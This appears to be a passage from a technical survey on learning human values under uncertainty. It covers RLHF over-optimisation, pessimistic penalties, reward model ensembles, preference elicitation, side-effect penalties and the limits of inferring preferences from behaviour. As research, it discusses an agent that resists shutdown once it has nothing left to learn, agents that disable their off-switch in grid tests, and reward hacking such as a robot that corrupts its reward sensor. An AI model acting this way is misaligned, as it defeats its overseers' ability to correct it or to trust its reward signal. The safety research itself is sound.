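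The ratio is how many times more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the reference model is. The average of its logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat{r}/\beta}$.

A penalty discourages the model from leaving the human baseline but doesn't prevent it, so the model loses the guarantee that comes with matching the baseline. It leaves wherever the predicted reward exceeds the penalty, including where the prediction is wrong. In practice, its answers often improve at first and then get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

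Errors matter most for answers that people rarely compared. Suppose people have compared answers A and B thousands of times and usually prefer A. They have compared answer C only once, with B, and C is bad enough that it had only a 25% chance of winning. If C did win, the estimate that best fits the data gives it the highest score the reward model allows, and a language model trained on that estimate always gives answer C. Comparing A with B thousands more times would not correct this.

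Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this can happen with any amount of data, using a problem with four answers in which planning for the best-fitting estimate loses at least 0.1 on average. Their alternative takes all the reward functions that fit the comparisons about as well as the best one and judges each policy by its lowest value under any of them, which is a lower confidence bound. In the same problem, this method's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

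Like maximin in inverse reward design, this rule needs a zero point. Zhu and colleagues measure every answer relative to a reference, and suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference. Relative to B, A has a high lower bound and C has a low one.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model can be seen as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the model near answers that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual KL penalty is too weak. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for an answer and the reference model's. They replace the logarithm with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself.

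Suppose the reference model gives a strange answer one time in 10,000, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer 10 points above all the others. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let the chi-squared penalty be half the amount by which the average ratio exceeds one.

| Penalty | How often the trained model gives the strange answer | Average gain if the score is right |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 69% | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared | 0.11% | 0.01 |

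The KL penalty for moving this far is about 5.7, which is less than the apparent gain of 6.9, while the chi-squared penalty is almost 2,400. But if the strange answer really is 10 points better, the cautious model misses nearly all of the improvement. As with the pot of gold and the lava, the comparisons can't distinguish a very good answer from a very bad one if nobody has seen such answers.

The algorithm is a one-line change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the resulting model performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the reference model. Other methods may need data that cover every policy the model could adopt. The proof assumes that people follow the noisy model of choice. Huang, Zhan and colleagues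 also show that no algorithm can achieve the same kind of guarantee if people's preferences need not follow any reward function.

Guarantees for earlier pessimistic versions of DPO assumed that the compared answers came from the reference model, or from something close to a known model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* drops that assumption. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its training penalty is equivalent to planning for the worst reward in a confidence set, if the reward is linear in the features.

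A developer can also apply pessimism without further training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as under the original model, so a small $n$ keeps the system close to its baseline. With 16 samples, the strange answer appears at most 0.16% of the time, but with 12,500 it is among the candidates 71% of the time and will be returned if the reward model mistakenly scores it highest.

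*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's score before picking one. An answer that scores 8 give or take 1 can then beat one that scores 10 give or take 5. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the shortfall of a similar rule shrinks inversely with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. The proof assumes a model of people's rewards, so the rate doesn't cover anything they care about that the model leaves out.

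### Reward models that err together

An ensemble of reward models gives a more direct estimate of uncertainty, because disagreement among the models serves as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used its judgements to train ensembles of five smaller reward models, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, to approximate how often human annotators disagree.

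With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles of reward models improved the final answers by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean and by about 75% when they were noisy. Using the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score, prevented over-optimisation even with 12,500 samples. Averaging the scores alone did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

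With reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty of 0.01, and the combination did not noticeably reduce quality. Without an ensemble, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers significantly worse. In this experiment, caution aimed at uncertain answers therefore harmed quality much less than caution about every change.

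Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models from different copies had to pick the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the reference model:

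| What picked the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five reward models from one pretrained copy | 87.3% |
| Average of five reward models from five pretrained copies | 90% |

They too had to fix the zero point before they could use cautious rules, because each reward model could have a different zero point for each question. They did this by pulling the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Even so, taking the lowest score usually did worse than taking the average.

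According to Hahami and colleagues, using the lowest score can do worse than using the average because it discards the other models' scores, which is a poor choice when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. The spread is also hard to estimate with few models. With five, the typical error in the variance is about 71% of the variance. They also blame training labels that record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win, which makes the reward models' confidence estimates less reliable.

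Shared errors are the more serious problem, because the models in the ensemble then agree and their agreement gives no warning. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, training with an ensemble did not prevent three such failures. A language model trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists. A model trained to summarise doubled the length of its summaries. One trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

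The lists show how an ensemble differs from a feasible set. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The data therefore gave little reason to think that people wanted more lists, and a reward function that penalises additional lists would probably have fitted them about as well. A planner that considered the whole feasible set would have had to consider that function. But the reward models in the ensemble had extrapolated from the data in much the same way, so even their lowest score was too high.

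Eisenstein and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods, such as Zhu and colleagues', that calculate a confidence set from a formula. Such a set accounts for the uncertainty from having too few comparisons, but assumes that the features the model learned in pretraining are adequate. If those features don't distinguish a useful list from a tiresome one, every reward function in the set will have the same error.

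Members of a more varied ensemble are less likely to share errors, but the ensemble requires more computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ensembles of small add-on modules take extra memory and computing time. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as several scoring heads on one shared network, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. But in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the most effective ensembles had separately pretrained members, and these require the most computation. Both those tests and Coste and colleagues' used reward models with at most three billion parameters, so the percentages they reported may not hold for current systems.

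Having people compare the trained model's own answers would address the cause. If they saw the lists and disliked them, the reward model could learn that. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that collecting feedback during training reduces over-optimisation but is often too costly or impractical.

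## Asking people and keeping options open

When feedback is hard to get, an agent should ask only questions whose answers could change what it does. The robot may not know how the woman feels about wheels on the hall carpet, but it doesn't need to ask while carrying tea from the study door to her window, because that route doesn't cross the hall.

### Questions that could change the plan

Regan and Boutilier designed an agent that starts with a lower and an upper bound on every reward. It asks whether a given reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, and either answer halves the interval. Because people find it hard to put numbers on their values, the agent can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

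Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest interval of possible values. "Current solution" multiplies that width by the time spent collecting the reward under the agent's current plan or the adversary's rival plan, whichever is longer, and picks the reward with the largest product. If neither plan collects a reward, learning more about it can't reduce the regret, so the rule doesn't select it.

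Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every second of driving. A second on paper adds somewhere between −10 and +10 points, and a second on the hall carpet somewhere between −50 and +50. As before, the straight route takes 23 seconds, three of them on the drawings, and the route by the wall takes 26. Under "Halve largest gap", the robot asks about the carpet. Under "Current solution", the carpet scores zero and paper scores 3 × 20 = 60, so the robot asks whether a second on paper is worth at least 0.

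| Answers so far | Possible value of a second on paper | Largest regret, over the drawings | Largest regret, by the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 to +10 | 27 | 33 |
| No to "at least 0" | −10 to 0 | 27 | 3 |
| No to "at least −5" | −10 to −5 | 27 | 0 |

After two answers, the robot can prove that the route by the wall is best. It still doesn't know whether the penalty for paper is 5 or 10 points a second, and it has learned nothing about the carpet.

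Regan and Boutilier found the same pattern on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, where a simulated user answered every question correctly. With "current solution", the largest possible regret fell to zero in under 100 questions on average, while the intervals kept 67.8% of their original total length. "Halve largest gap" cut the intervals to 15.6% of their original length but reduced regret more slowly. The agent had a close-to-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove this.

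Their larger test had 900 unknown rewards. The agent had to divide three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changed. Answering a question required a server to run a long simulation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards.

Regan and Boutilier also used a maximin plan to choose the questions. In the server problem, these questions covered just over 68% of the rewards and left more regret. On the random problems, questions based on regret soon led to better worst-case values than questions based on maximin, even though maximin optimises the worst case.

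The tea example suggests one reason. The maximin plan goes by the wall and avoids paper, so a robot that considers only this plan never asks about paper. If the woman had put down old sheets for it to drive on, it would always go around them. Minimax regret also counts missed gains, which is why the robot drove over the drawings when it couldn't ask. When it can ask first, counting missed gains leads it to ask about possible benefits (pots of gold) as well as possible harms (lava).

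### Choosing between reward functions

A designer can also answer questions about whole reward functions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who tunes a program that buys plane tickets until it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalise them because the program never wrongly picked one while she was watching. Inverse reward design would learn only that the nonstop flight was best.

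The active version gives Alice a short list of reward functions and asks which she would rather use. If neither function on the list penalises stops, the program will choose either a $6 overnight flight or an $8 daytime one, depending on which function she picks. She picks the function that leads to the $8 flight, which shows that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight. Her original reward function could not show this, but the restricted list makes her compare two flights that she would never otherwise have chosen.

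To choose the list, the program maximises the expected information gain,

$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_r\, H[\text{answer} \mid r],$$

where $H$ is entropy and $r$ is a candidate reward function. If half the candidates predict one answer with certainty and the other half predict the opposite, the question gains one bit. If Alice would toss a coin under every candidate, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the question gains nothing.

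Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers. In the flight task, the program chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. After as few as five questions, short lists of randomly chosen reward functions led to better choices on new flights than full inverse reward design did. Selecting the lists for information gain improved the choices further. In another test, the true reward function also depended on how features combined. A program built to treat reward as a simple weighted sum of features ended up with almost no uncertainty about its answer but chose badly.

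Liampas extended the method to batches of environments. In his tests, the original method came close to optimal after about 50 questions in one environment but never fully identified the reward function. The batch version identified it exactly after one to six questions, depending on the size and number of batches. But the simulated person had to answer each question separately for every environment in the batch, so the total was 10 to 30 answers. When Liampas asked for one answer per batch instead, the method never settled on a reward function.

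### When the options change

Information gain counts anything the agent learns about the reward function, whether or not it affects the present decision. This can waste questions, but the extra knowledge may be useful later. Suppose the robot has learned that the penalty for crossing paper is between 5 and 10 points a second. Somebody then leaves a bookcase by the wall, so the only way around the drawings is through the garden, which takes 46 seconds. The robot was guaranteed zero regret with the earlier choice of routes, but its regret could now be as high as 7 if it crosses the drawings and 8 if it goes through the garden.

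Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) warn in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, whereas a close approximation of the person's weights does. They set out to learn the weights because the policies available for allocating donor hearts change with the patients, the supply of organs and medical practice.

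They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems on six measures. In one comparison, the second system gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from disadvantaged communities. The algorithm keeps track of all the weightings of the six measures that fit the answers so far. It then looks for two systems that tie under the weighting at the centre of this set, so that either answer rules out a large part of the set. If 30 questions are not enough, it switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to finish.

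Twenty-six people, all from academic communities, completed the study. Each answered about 40 questions (range 17 to 74), then ten more as a test. Zilberstein and colleagues found that the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 91.2% ignoring errors where the weights rated the two systems almost equally good. Some participants had also explained their choices in writing. Language models that read these explanations predicted those participants' test answers no better than the weights did.

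Zilberstein and colleagues averaged everyone's weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result. In a simulation based on real records from 2019, it achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. But a policy that simply gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the measure people cared about most, and the detailed trade-offs added little in this case, though nobody could have been sure of that without asking people.

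### Acting so that mistakes can be undone

An agent that has to act before it gets an answer can at least avoid actions that would make the answer useless. If the robot drives over the drawings and the woman then explains what they were worth, it can't repair them.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this idea into a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its main reward function $R$ and some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the most reward the agent could still collect on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

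$$R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals and could still collect 10 on each if it did nothing. Driving onto the drawings would change these amounts to 0, 10 and 9, where the first drops to 0 because that goal needs clean paper. The penalty is $11\lambda/30$, or about $0.37\lambda$. If the robot moves towards the wall instead, the amounts are 10, 10 and 9, and the penalty is about $0.03\lambda$.

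The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues argue that an action such as breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that protects many arbitrary goals will often protect the correct one too. They tested this on five small grids, with agents that could earn a reward of 1 for completing a task.

| What the agent should avoid | Agent with no penalty | Attainable utility preservation | Relative reachability |
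|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agents normally had 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough in the crate test. The tests also show that caution can stop an agent from completing its task. Reaching the target ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and received the full penalty, which left a net reward of $1 - \lambda$ for finishing. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished.

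*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that the method provides no principled way to choose $\lambda$, requires the agent to work out the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, and gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. The method also misses harms that don't affect the agent's options. For example, a robot that wakes the woman at three in the morning can still pursue all its other goals afterwards.

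Relative reachability, the method in the last column, came first. It penalises an agent for losing access to states of the world (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*). If $B(x)$ is how easily the agent could have reached state $x$ from some baseline, and $C(x)$ is how easily it can reach $x$ now, the penalty is the average of $\max(B(x) - C(x), 0)$ over all states.

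They compared relative reachability with a simpler penalty that measures only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. In their experiment, a box blocks the way to a target. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where someone could still move it. The agent can't fully undo either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler penalty was therefore at its maximum either way, so the agent took the shorter path. With relative reachability, the agent almost always took the longer path, because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable.

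### What counts as doing nothing

Both methods need a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in two examples involving conveyor belts.

| Baseline | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes a sushi dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it, because an eaten dish is an irreversible change |
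| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have done anyway |
| The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step | Neither problem occurs |

The last baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that step. Turner and colleagues' method uses this baseline. The agent must also predict what would happen if it did nothing after the action, or it would miss delayed harms, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a moving belt.

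However, a pause isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash whenever the driver does nothing. If the agent's penalty is measured against doing nothing, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say such a default is hard to define for every task.

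Another choice is whether to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalise both. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. This is why relative reachability failed that test. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all changes can also discourage improvements that people want.

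### Handing the decision to a mentor

Deferring to a person who can take over is a more useful default than doing nothing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that defers to a mentor when its own worst case looks bad. The agent observes its rewards as it acts but doesn't know what new actions will lead to. It ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, and looks for the plan with the best worst case across those models.

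At each step, the agent also samples one plausible world and one plausible model of the mentor, and estimates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the agent's worst case is 0.4, its estimate for the mentor is 0.7 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers to the mentor 15% of the time. If the agent's worst case is zero, it always defers.

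Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event $E$ that has not happened before. The probability is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model. The constant $c_E$ is the relative probability of a second model, which is identical to the true one except that all rewards stop for ever once $E$ happens.

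The proof relies on partial identification. As long as nobody has driven over the drawings, no observation can distinguish the true model from the one in which driving over them ends all reward. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model that predicts no further reward stays on the agent's list, so the worst case for driving over the drawings is always zero reward. The designer doesn't need to have thought of drawings. The same reasoning applies to every new event, including good ones, so this agent would leave the pot of gold alone unless the mentor picked it up first.

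The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. Their theorems don't show how long the agent will need its mentor, and the calculations are impractical except with very simple models.

Their results are mathematical rather than experimental, but they work through a case in which the agent outperforms its mentor. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. It can improve on the mentor here because it has seen the results of both actions.

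### Costly questions, wrong answers and harmful delays

People get tired of answering questions. In the heart-transplant study, those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, while the others needed 40. A regret bound helps because it shows when another question can't be worth the trouble. After the woman's first "no", the robot can lose at most 3 points by going along the wall, which is equivalent to three seconds. If answering another question would take her five seconds, the robot should bring the tea along the wall without asking.

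People also answer wrongly, and a method that trusts every answer can treat a conclusion based on one mistake as proven. If the woman mishears the first question and replies "yes", the robot concludes that paper is worth between 0 and 10 points a second. The drawings route then has a largest regret of zero, which guarantees that it is best under that conclusion, so the robot drives over drawings that took her a month. Regan and Boutilier left the problem of wrong answers to later research. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for them by keeping weights that contradict an answer by only a small margin. This handles mistakes between options of nearly equal value but not misunderstandings, for which the robot would have to ask again in different words. Mindermann and colleagues treat each answer as evidence with a known error rate, so later answers can restore a candidate that conflicts with one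 answer, though someone has to estimate the error rate.

Some differences never come up in a question. Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava. Liampas's batches help because the agent can ask about new features once it has encountered them, and in his simulation it still identified the reward function after about 40 answers when each batch introduced new features. But the agent has to get through the first encounter safely and notice that the feature is new. Even a complete list of features may not be enough. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the best compromise between two people can take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of measures, if people's values can be any function that never decreases as a measure improves.

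Waiting for an answer can also do harm, as it would on the winding road. A mentor solves this only by responding in time, which Cohen and Hutter assume will happen. If nobody can respond in time, the designer has to choose a default in advance, as with the reference points in inverse reward design. That choice requires the same kind of knowledge about values that the agent lacks.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

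Uncertainty about values seems to give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the woman is equally likely to want the drawings filed, framed or thrown away. If it guesses, it has a one in three chance of doing something worth 1 to her and otherwise achieves nothing, so the expected value of guessing is 1/3. If it lets her switch it off and do the job herself, the result is worth 0.8, because she knows what she wants but is slower. Since 0.8 is more than 1/3, the robot should let her switch it off.

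The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argued that this reason is only temporary. As a third option, the robot can keep running, watch the woman until it knows what she wants, and then do the job itself. If that is worth 0.95, the robot prefers it to being switched off. Once it has learned everything it can, her reaching for the switch gives it no new information, so it has no further reason to defer. A robot that foresees this may resist the switch from the start. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose researchers want to build agents uncertain about human preferences.

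A robot that has correctly learned what the woman wants doesn't need to be switched off, but it can learn this only if her real wish is among the candidates it considers. If she wants the drawings photographed, which isn't on the list, the robot may settle on filing them and treat her objections as already accounted for. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and only needs to find out which colour that is. It is uncertain about human preferences and will listen carefully, but every candidate it considers involves paperclips. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* argues that learning what people want is the easy step, since even a permanently misaligned agent would have reasons to do it.

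Uncertainty that can never be resolved gives an agent no reason to keep asking people. Once it has learned all it can, an agent that maximises expected reward plans for the average of the remaining candidate reward functions. A maximin or minimax-regret agent doesn't average, but it also settles on a plan that no further evidence can change.

A more promising reply is to give the agent a reason to defer that doesn't depend on having more to learn. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent for avoiding shutdown, because doing so changes how well it could pursue almost any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that, unlike approaches based on uncertainty about human preferences, this doesn't require a correct description of the possible human reward functions. However, their evidence comes from one small grid, and a version of the agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the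 off switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1.

Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually stops consulting its mentor but stays cautious about new events. If no one has ever disabled the off-switch, a model in which disabling it ends all reward still fits everything the agent has seen. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, the agent then sees no advantage in causing such an unprecedented event. More learning cannot rule out that model until somebody disables the switch, at which point the protection ends.

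## When the pattern of human error is unknown

Every feasible set so far has depended on an assumption about how well people pursue what they value. We assumed that the woman acts optimally, falls short by at most a stated amount, or slips at random when two options are close. Real mistakes are less orderly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for ordinary goods. A robot that doesn't know which choices are mistakes has to use a single record of behaviour to infer both what a person wants and how she acts on it.

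### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong call the link between values and behaviour a planner. A planner $p$ maps a reward function $R$ to a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, laziness and bias. The pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in every state, so further recordings would add no information.

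Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. If the woman always sits by the window, all of these descriptions fit:

| How she chooses | What she values |
|---|---|
| She takes the better seat, apart from ordinary lapses | The window more than the desk |
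| She sits by the window whatever she values | Nothing (every reward is zero) |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Her own habits (1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other) |
| She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Breaking her habits (−1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other) |
| She does what the person in the first row would do if every value had the opposite sign | The desk more than the window |

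The last row comes from negating both the planner and the reward function in the first row. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour is the same. This woman dislikes the window, but she fails to avoid it exactly as reliably as the sensible woman reaches it.

If a person is rational, observing them in a new environment can remove some of the ambiguity, as it did in Amin and Singh's maze. But moving the woman's furniture wouldn't help us choose between these five descriptions, because each can also fit her behaviour in the rearranged room.

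Knowing how a mind works inside doesn't tell us what it wants either. Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses X, then press a second button until the outsider presses X again. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case X is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case X releases it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys. Anyone who reads the program can predict every press but still has no way to choose between these accounts.

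### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

A short program can compute the person's policy from the simplest compatible pair by applying its planner to its reward function. Another short program can turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs in the middle of the table, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input. The degenerate pairs are therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small fixed amount, however complicated the person is. The fully reversed pair differs from the sensible one only by the two minus signs. Leaving them out might save a few bits, but in a language whose built-in planner minimises its objective, the sensible pair may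 be the one that needs them.

This much can be proved, given a reasonable programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect her, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. An account that includes such judgements seems to need information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

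The conjecture may be wrong, because a long explanation can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The laws of physics, for example, take some space to write down, but they are much shorter than a list of everything that has ever happened. If people do have goals and flawed ways of pursuing them, the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might contain both.

Favouring the simplest explanation would help less here than it does in physics. Physicists mostly want predictions, and every compatible pair of goals and mistakes predicts the same behaviour. A robot that only had to predict where the woman will sit could use any row of the table. It needs to separate her goals from her mistakes only if it is meant to do better than she does, and the rows differ completely on what would be better. The shortest program for a human brain may also have many parts, none of which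 is clearly "the goal".

Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's account of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the penalties on complicated models that machine learning researchers use in practice. He still takes the proof as a sign that those penalties would fail too.

### Half of the largest possible regret

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that a robot that can't rule out any reward function can't limit the damage by much. Their agent observes its rewards, but the observations may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

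The proof compares two worlds with opposite true rewards. In the first, the true reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and some corruption turns true rewards into observed ones. In the second, every true reward $R$ is replaced by $1 - R$, and the corruption flips the reward back before doing what it did in the first world. The agent's observations are the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $T$ steps in the first world, it collects $T - G$ in the second.

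Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The most that any policy could collect in the second is then $T - m$. The agent's regrets in the two worlds are

$$M - G \quad \text{and} \quad (T - m) - (T - G) = G - m.$$

They add up to $M - m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is half of $M - m$ or more. Applying this to the world where $M - m$ is largest gives

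$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Even the most careful policy has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the worst possible policy. If the house robot stands in the shower, the interpretation of human values that favors the shower may be false. If it bakes cakes instead, the interpretation that favors cakes may be false, and standing in the shower may be as good as it seems.

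Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, extend this result to people. They replace the flipped reward with $-R$. Because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, observing that behaviour rules none out, and the bound still holds when the robot considers only compatible ones.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for feasible sets that contain reward functions together with their opposites. Every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case.

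### Buying safety with a bound on error

An illustration shows how much a robot gains from assuming that a person's mistakes are limited in size. A person picks option $a$ over option $b$. Each option is worth something between −1 and 1 to her, and her choice may be worse than the alternative by at most $t$:

$$r(b) - r(a) \leq t.$$

The robot must now choose for her, and it picks $b$ with probability $q$. If $a$ is better, it can be better by as much as 2, so the expected regret can reach $2q$. If $b$ is better, it is better by at most $t$, so the expected regret can reach $(1 - q)t$. Setting the two equal, as for the medical treatments, gives

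$$q = \frac{t}{2 + t} \quad \text{and a largest regret of} \quad \frac{2t}{2 + t}.$$

| Largest error assumed, $t$ | Probability of $b$ | Largest regret | Largest regret if the robot always copies her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

When $t$ is 2, the condition excludes nothing, so the robot tosses a coin and risks a regret of 1, half of the maximum. When $t$ is smaller, the human's choice becomes informative, and for small errors copying her is almost as good as the best mixture.

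Maximin on the raw values does not use her choice at any $t$. Even if she never makes a mistake, both options may be worth −1 to her, so $a$, $b$ and any mixture of them guarantee only −1, and the rule ranks them equally.

If the robot knows nothing about the person's errors, waiting is just another option worth somewhere between −1 and 1, so worst-case reasoning does not single it out, though people often expect it to. When $t$ is 2 and waiting is added to the list, a robot using minimax regret chooses each of the three options a third of the time, with a largest regret of 1.33. Always waiting or always choosing $a$ risks a regret of 2. If somebody lists waiting at the door and waiting in the hall separately, the chance that the robot waits rises to a half, although nobody has learned anything about waiting.

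Waiting is the maximin choice if the designer assumes it is worth exactly 0, because $a$ and $b$ could each be worth −1. That assumption doesn't come from the person's behaviour. Even with it, waiting is no better under minimax regret than tossing a coin between $a$ and $b$, since both have a maximum regret of 1.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

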